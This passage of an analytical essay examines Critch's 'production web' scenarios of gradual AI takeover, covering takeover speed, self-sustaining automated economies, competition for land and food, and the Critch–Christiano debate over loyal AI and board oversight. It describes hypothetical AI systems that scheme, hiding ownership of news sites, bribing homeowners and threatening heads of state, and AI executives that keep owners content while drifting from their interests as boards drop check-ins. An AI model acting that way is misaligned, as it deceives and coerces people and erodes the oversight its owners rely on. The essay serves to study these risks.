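Critch plays down speed because he thinks the structure of a situation, such as how strongly companies compete, makes a harmful process more or less likely at any speed. He still tells the fast stories because software makes most of the decisions in them, which lets computer scientists describe them in technical terms. He suggests that the easiest way for some researchers to prevent the outcomes in the slow stories might be to work on the fast ones first, then see what changes when people carry out some of the steps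 more slowly.

That approach leaves out how much speed affects the chance of correcting a mistake, though it may be a good way to do research. Suppose governments need a week to agree on a response. At Critch's rate, one factory becomes about 280,000 in that week. If the number of factories doubled once a year instead, it would grow by little more than 1% that week, and governments would face almost the same problem as before.

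Critch accepts this argument in the case of war. He also tells stories about "flash wars", which automated systems start by mistake, and observes that slower wars leave more chances for someone to make peace. A fast war might therefore be more likely to cause extinction, though he adds that a slow one could still kill everyone if both sides reluctantly kept building deadlier robots. The same reasoning applies to an economy. An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, argues more generally that slower progress gives people time to find and fix problems with their safety methods before AI becomes much more powerful. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) treats the production web and the "flash economy", Critch's other name for story 1d, as separate scenarios.

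People in the slow version have time to act, but low prices and comfortable retirements give them little reason to. The slow version requires governments and companies to keep failing to cooperate for years, even as evidence of harm builds up. In the fast version they only have to fail for a few months, but the AI has to be far more capable and some of it has to scheme.

I use "scheming" to mean planning to mislead people or weaken their resistance. In 1d, a DAO hides the fact that it runs news sites, homeowners receive yachts so that they won't demand regulation, and drones threaten heads of state. The slow version doesn't need scheming. Its companies may appease people, but software that only pursued sales would also do that, by keeping prices low. The fast version overcomes resistance through deception and threats, while the slow one does so through years of growing dependence.

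This makes it harder to accept Critch's claim that the outcome depends little on which agents play which part. A DAO that only introduced companies to each other and took a commission would never threaten a president. Critch could answer that only one DAO has to come up with a tactic, because the others will copy it if it works. That is what happens with the news sites, and it resembles the way competition pushes reluctant boards to automate. But somebody must first build a system that can invent such tactics and will use them, whereas in the slow version ordinary business software is enough to start the process.

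## Could automated firms prosper without human customers, and would people then run short?

By step 4, the companies in the production web no longer need workers, but workers are also customers. One objection is that production makes no sense without consumers. If nobody earns a wage, nobody buys cars, so the car makers stop ordering batteries and the battery company closes, however good its software is.

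In February 2026, Citrini Research's fictional *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* brought this worry to Wall Street. It is set in June 2028, after AI has replaced many office workers. Output keeps rising, but the replaced workers spend less and consumer businesses decline. Pundits in the story call the extra output "Ghost GDP" because it appears in the national accounts but never circulates. According to Fortune (2026), the story's central problem is that machines spend nothing on discretionary goods. The trading firm Citadel Securities disputed the economics, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*.

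Companies that sell to households would suffer without human customers. But many companies sell only to other companies, and machines would still need steel, spare parts and electricity.

### An old argument about coal and iron

The economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky made this point early in the twentieth century. He imagined an economy in which machines had replaced every worker except one, and coal and iron went into producing more coal and iron until the deposits ran out. In a passage that Rosa Luxemburg quotes, he wrote that supply need not exceed demand, however little people consume, provided that each branch of production grows in the right proportion to the others.

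The Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin (1925), in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, called this a mad utopia. He argued that mines and foundries are early stages in making things like linen, so more machines must eventually mean more linen, and somebody has to buy it. If coal and iron served only to make more coal and iron, he argued, the last worker's labor would be pointless.

Bukharin's first point fits the early years of the production web, when goods are cheap and plentiful. His second is that the closed economy is pointless, but it could still exist. In a recent lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek says he thinks an economy could be run entirely by and for machines, with no human demand, although he adds that people would not want this.

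### Alexander's loop, and his case against it

In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander's battery company ends up supplying only other automated companies. He then reduces the idea to two firms. One uses steel to make mining robots, which it sells for money or for cheap enough steel. The other uses mining robots to make steel, which it sells for money or for cheap enough robots. The two could keep supplying each other, and growing, whether or not anyone else wanted steel or robots.

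Alexander then argues against his own example by asking where companies come from. The first companies must have sold to people, because nobody else existed to buy. The next ones sold to those companies, and so on. Every company should therefore serve some human demand at the end of a chain. A rich person could pay for a loop of companies that served nobody, but would have no reason to. A philanthropist might create a company that exists only to fund mathematics, but it would influence the economy only in proportion to its money.

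He makes a similar argument about ownership. People invested in the first company, which may have invested in a second, and the second in a third. However long the chain, people should remain what he calls the stockholders of last resort, though he adds a question mark to this claim.

Arithmetic supports him, at least about where the money goes. Suppose the steel company owns 90% of the robot company, the robot company owns 90% of the steel company, and people own the other 10% of each. When either company pays a dividend, 90% of it goes to the other company, which can pay it out again. If both keep paying out what they receive, every dollar eventually reaches people. The money would never reach people only if the two companies owned each other completely.

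At each company's annual meeting, software acting for the other company casts 90% of the votes. So although people are entitled to all the profit, they can't decide anything, including whether either company ever pays a dividend. Real shareholders already have a mild version of this problem. In his slides *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), Korinek describes large technology companies as forerunners of economically independent AI, because they absorb vast resources to maintain and improve themselves while their shareholders have very limited control.

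Sometimes nobody may be able to find the shareholder of last resort. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) gives the example of an automated newsletter that, with automated payments and smart contracts, could run indefinitely without human oversight. The article separates systems with traceable owners from those with untraceable ones, and Alexander's argument is much weaker for the second group. If the newsletter's earnings pile up in an account that no living person can open, it hardly matters whether a person started it.

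Alexander allows that accidents are the main exception to his argument. He mentions two pricing programs that reacted to each other until a book about fly genetics cost more than $20 million. He also describes a slower kind of accident. Suppose a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the nearest human customer, and each layer's goals differ slightly from those of the layer below it. The hundredth layer's goals could end up very different from what people want.

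How far the last layer's aims differ from the first's depends on the size of each deviation. If each layer's aims have a correlation of 0.99 with those of the layer below, and the deviations are independent, these correlations multiply along the chain, leaving a correlation of about 0.37 between the first layer and the hundredth. With a correlation of 0.999 per layer, the result would be about 0.9. Small improvements in how well companies serve their customers therefore make a large difference in a long chain.

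Payment corrects some of this drift, because a mine that delivers the wrong ore loses its customer. But the customer checks the ore only against its own requirements, and if those have already drifted, it passes the error on even when the ore is exactly what it ordered. Alexander gives the example of a plan to build floating platforms midway between New York and London, so that traders could profit from tiny delays in market signals. Everyone in that supply chain could do excellent work, and it could still be unclear which human need the platforms met.

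### How fast could two companies grow on their own?

Alexander says he doesn't know whether an entire economy could sustain itself in a loop, but the calculation for two companies is short. The table gives made-up quantities of the inputs each product uses up in one production period.

| Used up | To make one tonne of steel | To make one robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Steel** | None | 4 tonnes |
| **Robots** | 0.1 | 0.2 |

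Suppose the companies start with 540 tonnes of steel and 100 robots. The robot company uses all the steel to make 135 new robots, and wears out 27 old ones doing so. The steel company wears out the other 73 old robots and makes 730 tonnes of steel. Both stocks have grown by 35%, so the companies can repeat this on a larger scale.

The general method is to write the table as a matrix and find its largest eigenvalue, λ. This number is the fraction of output that the loop must put back in just to repeat itself, when it makes the two goods in the proportions that let both grow at the same rate. Here it solves

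λ² − 0.2λ − 0.4 = 0

which gives λ ≈ 0.74. Each period's output is therefore 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times the input. If λ is below 1, the loop can grow. If λ is above 1, it shrinks however cleverly the companies trade.

| Robots used up per tonne of steel | λ | Growth per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 79% |
| 0.10 | 0.74 | 35% |
| 0.15 | 0.88 | 14% |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.10 | −10% |

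At 0.2 robots a tonne, the loop only just sustains itself. Worse ore or less durable robots would then make it collapse, with or without customers.

Contrary to the demand objection, human purchases in this example hold back the loop's growth, because each robot people take home is one that can't make steel. Human buyers could take about 26% of all the steel and robots each period, and the stocks would stay level. The loop would grow if they took less and shrink if they took more. Human buyers would be useful to the companies only if they supplied something in return that the companies couldn't make.

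The mathematician John von Neumann (1945), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, worked out the theory for any number of goods and production methods. In his model, companies make goods from other goods, possibly in circles, and reinvest everything beyond the necessities of life. He proved that such an economy has a single maximum rate of balanced growth, and noted that its output could shrink if the available methods were unproductive. Workers in the model resemble machines in one respect, because their food is an input to production. Peskin (2019), in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium*, observes that the model makes no distinction between producers and consumers.

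Binder used the same method in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, with two extra industries for robots and computing, and his estimate of a yearly doubling is the real-world counterpart of the 35% above. In the economy that grows fastest, machinery rises from about 1% of output today to 17%, and construction from 5% to nearly 20%, while consumer goods drop out because no factory uses them. Adding consumers back slows growth, and Binder estimates that an automated economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

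These calculations show that a closed loop is feasible if AI and robots can do all the work, but not that anybody would set one up. They also depend on the loop being complete. Suppose each robot needs a special bearing that only an outside company makes. The loop must then sell something to pay for bearings, and if the outside company sells mostly to households, a collapse in consumer spending could put it out of business and stop the robots too. The demand objection is therefore serious until step 4, when the web can do without outside suppliers.

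### Who would pay for it, and why?

Somebody has to finance the loop before it can support itself. Edhan and Hellman (2026) study this problem in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*. Investment comes out of savings, and workers provide some of those savings from their wages, so automation that cuts wages too quickly can undermine its own funding. They define "breakaway" as the point where savings from the earnings of machines and AI systems are enough to pay for further automation.

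Suppose an economy earns 100 and must invest 30 to keep automating. Owners of machines and AI earn 50 and save half, while workers earn 50 and save a tenth. Together they save 30, so automation still needs the workers' 5. If the owners' income later rises to 70, they save 35 and can fund the automation without workers' savings. Edhan and Hellman find that a round of automation can bring an economy closer to breakaway even if it slightly reduces total output, provided it shifts enough income to owners. Companies could therefore become independent of workers' savings without becoming much more productive.

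A production web would have to pass two tests, one about money (breakaway) and one about materials (the eigenvalue). Neither test requires consumers to buy the final product.

Two readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* disagreed about why anyone would want production to keep growing. One asked who would be buying a car every other day, since people in control of the economy would want only so much. The other compared such growth to building automated factories on an alien planet, where it doesn't depend on whether the local animals want the products. The first objected that this assumed people had lost control. The second answered that people in control might still want endless production for an arms race or to remake the world to fit an ideology. The first accepted that this could happen, but didn't see it as a normal extension of today's economy.

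An automated sector with no final customers could also arise from a more ordinary motive, the wish to have more to spend later. In its second part, *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes investors who divert some of the economy's output into a fully automated sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. They may intend to spend the proceeds one day. But if the sector grows by 35% a period, waiting one more period gives them 35% more to spend, and waiting ten gives them about twenty times as much. If they keep waiting, the sector never gets a final customer, though none of them wanted that outcome. Some investors would surely cash in early, so this is most likely to happen where rivals punish those who do or where software makes the decision.

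A loop could also spread without a founder. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a chapter for an economics handbook, describes a model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for people or copies of itself. Some "mutant machines" tend to copy themselves faster than the normal one-for-one rate, and buyers can't perfectly tell them from the others. Prices then fail to direct resources to where they do the most good. This is one way Alexander's "accident" could happen. It requires both variation in how machines reproduce and buyers who can't inspect them well, so better inspection should weaken it.

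Alexander's historical argument still holds as a description of how companies begin. The production web starts with companies that serve people, as he says it should. It becomes a closed loop later, as those companies choose faster suppliers and put off payouts, without anyone having to intend that result.

### From a smaller share of income to a shortage

None of this harms people by itself. A mining-robot loop on the Moon could grow for centuries without anyone going hungry. The harm in step 8 occurs because people and machines both need some things that nobody can make more of. Von Neumann left this problem out because he assumed the economy could expand its natural resources without limit.

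In *Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2018), Korinek treats people and AI systems alike, as entities that supply work and absorb resources, and asks how many of each an economy can support. If machines aren't very productive, they compete with people, and every extra machine leaves less for people. If machines are productive enough, the two are "symbiotic", meaning that more machines can allow more people to live. The production web has very productive machines, so the danger is that people might no longer be able to pay for their part of the output, rather than that there would be too little of it.

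Most people get their share of economic output mainly through wages. Korinek expects competition to push the wage for any job a machine can do down towards the cost of the machine. In one of his simulations, wages rise until AI has automated about 80% of tasks, and then collapse. So a long period of rising pay, like the good years in Critch's story, would not be evidence against a later collapse.

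Economists disagree about whether this will happen. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that workers have kept a large share of income so far because hammers lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them. Full automation would remove this limit, they argue, and inequality would then probably keep increasing. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* points out that most estimates find companies can't easily replace labour with capital, which has kept capital's share of income in check. Those estimates come from economies that still need workers, so they give reason to doubt that the shift has begun but can't settle what would happen after it.

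A smaller share of income doesn't necessarily make people poorer. If people's share fell from 60% to 1% while the economy grew a thousandfold, they could buy almost 17 times as many manufactured goods as before. But the amount of land would stay the same, so they might be able to afford only 1% of it, which could leave them without land to grow food.

Cheap goods don't automatically make land expensive, though. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with one automated good and one good in fixed supply. The fixed good becomes more expensive only if the economy devotes fewer resources to the automated one. If robots halve in price and people buy three times as many, people spend more on robots and have less left to bid for land. The buyers in Song's model are consumers, who eventually have enough of most things. An automated company's demand for land, however,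 would tend to grow with its production, because it needs somewhere to put every new factory.

### A hectare of wheat or a hectare of solar panels

This example uses round numbers to show the sizes involved. A hectare that yields 4 tonnes of wheat a year, at $200 a tonne, brings in $800. A hectare of solar farm that generates 1,000 megawatt-hours a year, at $40 each, brings in $40,000, fifty times as much.

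Revenue exaggerates the difference, because solar panels cost far more than seed. How much each bidder can offer for land depends on what it has left after other costs. Suppose equipment, finance and upkeep take $37,000 of the solar revenue, while seed, fertiliser and machinery take $550 of the wheat revenue.

| Per hectare, per year | Wheat | Solar panels |
|---|---|---|
| **Revenue** | $800 | $40,000 |
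| **Other costs** | $550 | $37,000 |
| **Most the user could pay for the land** | $250 | $3,000 |

The solar company can offer twelve times as much rent, so it can outbid farmers without disliking them or even knowing that they exist. A landowner who takes the better offer is behaving normally, and some landowners would be farmers themselves.

As solar panels replaced wheat fields, wheat would become scarcer and its price would rise until some farmers could match the solar company's offer. With these costs, that would happen at about $890 a tonne. An adult could get enough calories for a year from around 270 kilograms of wheat, which would cost $240 instead of $54. Most people in rich countries could easily afford that, but someone with no wage, savings or land could not. The price would rise further if automated companies kept growing and bidding more.

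They would probably take other land first, such as deserts, which are sunnier than wheat fields and much cheaper. The world uses roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and solar farms like this one could generate all of it on 30 million hectares, about one five-hundredth of the Earth's land. If electricity production doubled eight times, panels would cover about half the land, and a ninth doubling would cover the rest.

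If the first two doublings took four years and two years, as Binder estimates, and the rest took a year each, all the doublings would take 13 years. The shortage would be hard to see until near the end, since panels would cover only an eighth of the land after the sixth doubling. Nuclear power or panels at sea would postpone the shortage, while land used for factories, mines and roads would bring it forward.

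### Water, energy and air

The same reasoning applies to water, but with a different limit. Growing a tonne of wheat takes very roughly 1,000 cubic metres of water, much of it rain. A farmer who gets $200 for the tonne therefore can't pay more than about 20 cents per cubic metre, even with no other costs. A chip factory could pay many times that. Irrigation would be priced out first, well before drinking water.

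Drinking water is easier to protect because each person needs only about one cubic metre a year. Producing that much from seawater takes around 3.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs 14 cents at the price above. Treatment plants and pipes add to the cost, and inland towns would pay more, but on the coast drinking water could become unaffordable only if energy did too.

Energy therefore matters more than it first appears, because it can replace some of the other things people might lose. Korinek sees many reasons to expect wages to fall faster than energy prices, and points out that food takes a lot of energy to produce. If wages did fall faster, a family's electricity bill could shrink and still become harder to pay.

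Competition for physical goods might hurt people most early on. When robots first become able to do most physical work, Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods to rise for a while. Idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in them during the boom. People could therefore face higher prices while they still had wages, and lose the wages later. He estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so people and factories could compete for materials such as copper and concrete for a long time.

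Oxygen, the third resource in Critch's ending, doesn't fit this pattern, because nobody owns the air or can be outbid for it. Companies could use it up or poison it because it is free. But it is also the hardest of the three to exhaust. Burning fossil fuels currently removes only a few thousandths of one per cent of the atmosphere's oxygen each year. A machine economy that burned vastly more would run short of fuel, or overheat the planet, long before people ran short of oxygen. It is more believable that companies would poison the air than that they would use up its oxygen.

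### What would protect people?

Owning land is the most direct protection, since a farmer whose field attracts higher bids gets richer. Song's model gives a simple formula for how much of a scarce resource a group ends up using:

share used = (1 − δ) × share of other wealth + δ × share of the resource owned

After paying for automated goods, everyone spends a fraction δ of their remaining budget on the scarce resource. Suppose that resource is land, δ is one half, and people own 60% of the land but only 2% of other wealth. They use 31% of the land and rent out the rest of what they own. If they had sold all their land and spent the money, they would use 1%.

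That is too little to live on. At 4 tonnes a hectare, a wheat diet for eight billion people takes about 540 million hectares, which is 3.6% of the Earth's land or roughly a third of its cropland. The danger is that families would sell their land. Each family might get a fair price, far more than farming would ever have earned, but its grandchildren would have to pay as much to rent land as the automated companies could.

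Shares in the companies would also protect people. Alexander imagines governments or charities giving every citizen a few shares in the ascended economy, and thinks this would be a very good outcome, at least for a time. Citizens' incomes would then grow with the bids they had to match. Cross-ownership limits this protection, because shareholders can't buy food with their shares if they can't make the company pay a dividend. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers a more extreme case, a "dual" economy in which human-owned companies no longer control the proceeds of AI services. Inequality might be fairly limited there, but only within the human part of the economy.

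A tax could have the same effect as ownership. If every hectare earned the same rent, a tax of about 4% on all land rents would pay the rent on enough land to feed everyone. Korinek notes that governments now depend mainly on taxing labour, and would have to switch first to taxing consumption and eventually AI capital. Zoning instead takes land out of the auction. If the law reserves the field for crops, the solar company's offer of $3,000 makes no difference. The tax and the zoning both last only as long as governments can enforce them, which story 1c puts in doubt.

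Feeding everyone would take up a small part of a huge economy, so even owners or AI systems that gave human survival only a little weight could easily do it. But software that aims only to increase production would have a reason to put factories on the 3.6% of land used to keep people alive. The reader who imagined factories on an alien planet also considered a case where the animals lived on something the factories needed. The builders could trade with the animals, trick them, push them out or kill them, and output would grow in every case.

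Competition for land could plausibly leave the poorest people without food, much as famines have struck places where food was available to anyone who could pay. But high prices alone don't explain how everyone dies in Critch's ending. The companies' shareholders would be among the richest people in the world, and as long as they could spend their profits, they could outbid anyone who wanted farmland for solar panels. For everyone to die, either the companies must destroy things that nobody owns, such as a stable climate, or the shareholders must lose the use of their wealth. Alexander thought the second could happen even with obedient software, because an instruction to maximise shareholder value doesn't require keeping the shareholders alive.

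## Would firms whose AI is loyal to its owners still end up here?

Readers who commented on Critch's post argued mostly about why the shareholders in his story died with everyone else even though they were rich. Paul Christiano, who once ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, blamed ordinary misalignment. They thought the AI systems in the story didn't do what their owners wanted, and that having many such systems instead of one changed little. Critch thought competition could lead to the same ending even if every AI system began by serving its board well.

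The answer affects what researchers should work on. If Christiano and Kosoy are right, learning to make one AI system loyal to one owner would remove most of the danger. If Critch is right, companies with loyal AI would still need better ways to reach agreements with each other.

### What would a loyal chief executive do?

Christiano accepted that a company with aligned AI would also automate fully, join the network of automated suppliers and produce as efficiently as it could. But he asked at what point it would start using its resources against its shareholders. He argued that competition explains why companies produce and reinvest so much, but doesn't determine what they finally do with the proceeds.

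Suppose the directors of the battery company no longer understand what it is doing. Christiano would expect an aligned AI chief executive to explain it to them, especially since the coming disaster would be bad for automated companies too. He would also expect the system to pay shareholders a dividend when they asked for one and, if food ran short, to work as hard to secure farmland for them as it does to secure lithium for the factory. No AI system in Critch's story does any of this. Christiano read Critch's line about the systems' opaque, trained objectives as an admission that they were misaligned.

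In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Christiano described a failure that looks a lot like steps 6 and 7. A very rich person gives subordinates instructions that never lead to anything, and can't find out whom to hold accountable. Christiano therefore agrees that owners could lose control in roughly the way Critch describes, but he disagrees about the cause.

Kosoy saw two problems that could arise only with many AI systems. Systems loyal to different owners might create a tragedy of the commons, in which each does what is best for its own owner and all the owners end up worse off. Critch replied that this was what he had in mind. Loyal systems might also have to compete with disloyal ones already in use, so they would have to perform nearly as well. But Kosoy thought people with loyal AI could ask it to design systems that cooperate better. Another reader wondered why several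 automated chief executives wouldn't each warn their boards about the race and then approach the other companies with a plan to slow it down.

### The board that stops checking

Critch answered by describing how a board might give up control. At first, the directors hold regular "alignment check-ins" with the AI chief executive to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the system to act without them more and more often. It warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely. They tell it to carry on, because they think done is better than perfect. Each board wishes the others would stop handing over decisions, but the boards never reach an agreement. Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle.

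The company has become less aligned with its owners even though its AI system followed instructions throughout. Critch calls this a bargaining failure, and concedes that he should have used the term more in the original stories. He thinks companies manage to agree on simple aims, such as producing more, but not on complicated ones, such as protecting what people value.

A small game shows what must be true for this argument to hold. Two companies share a market worth 20 a year. If both hold check-ins, or neither does, each earns 10. If only one drops them, it is faster and earns 15, leaving 5 for its rival. But without check-ins, a company's AI drifts from what its owners want, which costs them h. The table shows what one company's owners receive.

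| | Rival keeps check-ins | Rival drops check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep check-ins** | 10 | 5 |
| **Drop check-ins** | 15 − h | 10 − h |

If h is 3, a firm's owners get more by dropping the check-ins, whatever the rival does. They get 12 instead of 10 if the rival keeps its check-ins, and 7 instead of 5 if it drops them. Both boards therefore drop them, and both end up with 7 instead of 10. A warning from the AI wouldn't change this, because the boards already know they would both do better by keeping the check-ins. To do that, they need an agreement they can enforce.

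If h is 0, both boards drop the check-ins and still receive 10 each, because the AI serves the owners just as well without them. This is the kind of company Christiano has in mind. If h is more than 5, no board that knows this will drop the check-ins. Critch's argument therefore works only if the AI is loyal enough that boards are tempted to leave it alone, but not loyal enough for that to be safe. A summary in the Alignment Newsletter similarly concluded that the story would stop being plausible if people largely fixed either alignment or coordination, and Critch agreed.

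Boards might also misjudge h. If both boards believe h is 3 and it is really 9, each ends up with 1. Christiano pointed out that many customers would be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that seemed to do a good job and passed the best available audits, so commercial pressure might not make AI safe. Such errors make Critch's outcome more likely, but they come from failing to detect misalignment, which is the problem Christiano wants researchers to solve.

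Christiano also denied that Critch's AI chief executive was ever aligned. He wrote that keeping an owner content with each decision while drifting further from what the owner really wants is "a paradigm example of being misaligned". If someone takes your belongings and will return them only if you check every day, the main problem isn't that you don't check.

Another participant suggested that Christiano and Critch were imagining different kinds of check-in. If a small team could do one in a couple of days, the system would need only light correction, and better rules on oversight might keep it on course. If each check-in took a large share of the effort of training the system, the system would have been badly misaligned from the start. The participant guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to become much harder as AI improved, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become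 too slow for a competitive company.

### Is alignment all or nothing?

Critch and Christiano also used the word "aligned" differently. Critch sees alignment as a matter of degree and objected that Christiano treated it as a yes-or-no property. Critch thinks it is unsafe to round a number just below 1 up to 1. Raising 0.9999 to the millionth power gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is practically zero, whereas rounding it to 1 first gives 1.

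Christiano was willing to talk about degrees of alignment, but he objected that the systems in the story know they could do something much better for their owners and don't care. That would put them far below 0.9999.

Critch's calculation also assumes that errors multiply. Suppose the battery company's AI places a million orders, and each is 0.01% worse than the owners would like. If the orders are independent, the owners lose 0.01% of the total value and probably never notice. The errors would multiply if each decision built on the one before, for example if the system kept revising its own goals or designing its own successors.

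Even when errors multiply, corrections can stop them from building up. The next table assumes that every check-in resets alignment to 1 and that each decision in between multiplies it by 0.9999.

| Decisions between check-ins | Alignment just before the next one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.00005 |

On these assumptions, a company can tolerate a slightly imperfect AI as long as its board keeps checking. The numbers therefore support Critch's worry about boards that stop checking, but they don't show that small flaws are fatal on their own.

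Critch suggests that the system might not need a board to correct it, because there could be a "basin of convergence" around perfect alignment, within which a system would keep moving closer to it. For instance, a mostly loyal AI might notice that it was drifting and ask its owners to correct it. Critch doubts that the basin is very wide, and suspects that its limits depend on how other companies and governments are bargaining. Neither he nor Christiano had evidence about its width.

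### How much does it cost to care about people?

Critch had another worry that would apply even to perfectly loyal AI. He thinks organisations that aim only to acquire more resources tend to defeat those with other aims, such as good relationships between parents and children. An owner who spent money on people might then lose out to one who reinvested everything.

Christiano replied that this would happen very slowly. He estimated that if the average saver put aside 99% and he put aside only 95%, his share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold.

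The result depends on what people save from. Suppose everyone earns the same return and saves a fixed fraction of their income. Their wealth then grows in proportion to their savings rate. By the time total wealth has multiplied by G, the share of someone who saves a fraction s, when the average is a, has multiplied by

G^(s/a − 1)

With Christiano's numbers, this is

10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

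His share would fall to about 69% of its original size, not to half, so the calculation supports him more strongly than he claimed. The share could halve under different assumptions. If some people keep 95% of everything they own each period, not just of their income, and others keep 99%, the lower saver's share shrinks by about 4% a period however fast the economy grows. It halves in about 17 periods, and the economy would have to grow by roughly 73% a period to become 10,000 times larger in that time. At 3% growth a period, the economy would take 312 periods to grow that much, and the share would fall to about three millionths of its original size.

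The table uses the first assumption, saving from income, with an average savings rate of 99%.

| Savings rate | Share of world wealth, compared with the start | Wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% | 6,900 times |
| 90% | 43% | 4,300 times |
| 75% | 11% | 1,100 times |
| 50% | 1% | 100 times |
| 25% | 0.1% | 10 times |

The last row is close to the world's savings rate today, which Christiano puts at 25%. Even people who saved so little would end up ten times richer, but their share would shrink to a thousandth of its original size, so they would be badly placed to bid for farmland. Someone who saved 95% would be much safer, and could still spend 5% of an income 6,900 times as large as before. Christiano argued that keeping people safe and comfortable would cost very little by comparison. He noted that taxes usually move far more than this from high savers to low savers,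 and asked what had happened to taxes in Critch's story.

Critch agreed that supporting people would cost almost nothing in the long run, but he worried that owners who ignored human values might gain a larger advantage in the early years. The formula leaves this out because it gives everyone the same return. If careful owners saved as much as everyone else but earned returns one tenth below average, their share would fall to about 40% of its starting level over the same 10,000-fold growth. That is a bigger loss than saving 95% would cause, so the outcome depends heavily on whether ruthless owners would earn more.

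### Why would the ruthless rival win?

Critch imagined two cultures, A and B, which both want to preserve human values. A group within A begins to put efficiency ahead of those values, but the change is too subtle to prompt the leaders of A and B to meet and regulate it. A becomes more productive and starts to threaten B, perhaps through fully automated companies. By then, A's leaders have little power over the group. B responds by letting a similar group grow. This can happen even if every AI system is loyal to the people who use it, because those people's priorities have changed.

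Christiano asked why the ruthless group would get ahead, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest to gain influence. He suggested that ruthless owners might use misaligned AI that others considered too dangerous, but Critch had said that the owners' AI was aligned. They might also reinvest more, though this probably matters little, judging by the savings calculation. Or they might cooperate better because they all want the same thing, an idea that Christiano credited to Wei Dai, another writer on the forum.

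Critch chose the last of these. He argued that when a culture that cares about people wants more influence, the easiest way to get it is often to copy ruthless organisations or invest in them. Such organisations then become more common, and they can cooperate with each other because "more power" is a simple goal to share. Christiano agreed that they would have an advantage once everyone was copying them, but said this didn't explain why anyone would start copying them.

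He asked for a concrete example. Suppose America and China both make widgets, a stand-in for any product. He wanted to know how the two industries would cooperate better than the two countries do. They might share technical knowledge, but an American company that gave its knowledge to Chinese rivals would lose business to one that sold it. Selling it would also benefit America. Competition between companies therefore seemed to select against the cooperation that Critch needed.

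Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. In standard economics, this can happen when one monopoly buys from another. If each adds its own mark-up, the final price can be so high that both earn less than they would by agreeing on a lower one. Automated companies that negotiate quickly might find more of these deals. But the extra profit would still belong to their shareholders, so the example doesn't explain how shareholders lose it.

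Critch added that the parts of a company that bargain best might be the fastest and simplest ones, which care least about people, and that they might gradually take over the rest. This is closer to a mechanism because it would help explain how loyalty could fade even while each deal looked good for the company. But he gave no example, and the exchange ended with his plan to write a new post about the confusions.

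### Loyal to the shareholders or to the share price?

Christiano assumed that companies exist to benefit their shareholders. Drexler, in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, questioned whether companies have this goal even today. They usually try to maximise the value of their shares, and he gave three examples of how this can hurt the shareholders themselves.

- A company raises its share price by doing something that poisons the shareholder or the surrounding society.
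- A company makes its customers dependent on it and then exploits them, and the shareholder is also a customer.
- A company gains a little value by destroying a competitor whose shares the same person owns.

In the third example, an investor might own 1% of each of two battery companies. One becomes $1 billion more valuable by driving the other, worth $3 billion, out of business. The investor gains $10 million on the first holding and loses $30 million on the second. Many people are in this position without thinking about it, because diversified funds usually hold shares in competing companies.

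This weakens an important part of Christiano's argument. An AI that faithfully did a chief executive's job might be loyal to the share price, and could then poison a river without disobeying anybody. Christiano would probably call it misaligned, because the shareholders don't want to be poisoned. But to avoid the problem, somebody would have to give the AI a different goal from the one Drexler says companies usually have. An AI that worked for the investor could bring about that change by voting against the chief executive at both companies, if enough other investors' AIs did the same.

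### Later versions of the dispute

Critch (2024) suggested in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI* that loyal AI might also fail to save people because some owners might not want it to. He uses "successionism" to mean accepting machines as a species that will replace humanity. He expects 1% to 10% of people to tolerate an economy that gradually excludes humans, and to gain power from it until they die too. He puts the chance of human extinction by this route at 50%, on top of a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first AI systems with general abilities. In 2021 he put the chance of extinction through a race between cultures this century at 10% or more.

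This answers Christiano's question about the shareholders, because an obedient AI wouldn't protect an owner who didn't want protection. However, Critch bases the claim on conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI, of whom he thinks more than 1%, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel comfortable with causing human extinction. Those conversations are weak evidence about the people who own most companies. One reader objected that people who strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power, so getting people to agree that extinction was coming would be harder than finding support for stopping it.

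Reinvesting everything wouldn't give successionists control either. Suppose they own 5% of all wealth and save their whole income, while everyone else saves 95%. Once the economy had grown 10,000-fold, they would still own only about 8%. They would need another advantage, such as faster companies or other people's willingness to copy them. Christiano had already asked Critch to explain where such an advantage would come from.

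*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and others, argues that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough. In the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an article about the paper, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked whether this would still be true if everyone had a loyal AI to represent them. Duvenaud replied that it would, and that even fully aligned representatives wouldn't necessarily solve important collective action problems in people's favour.

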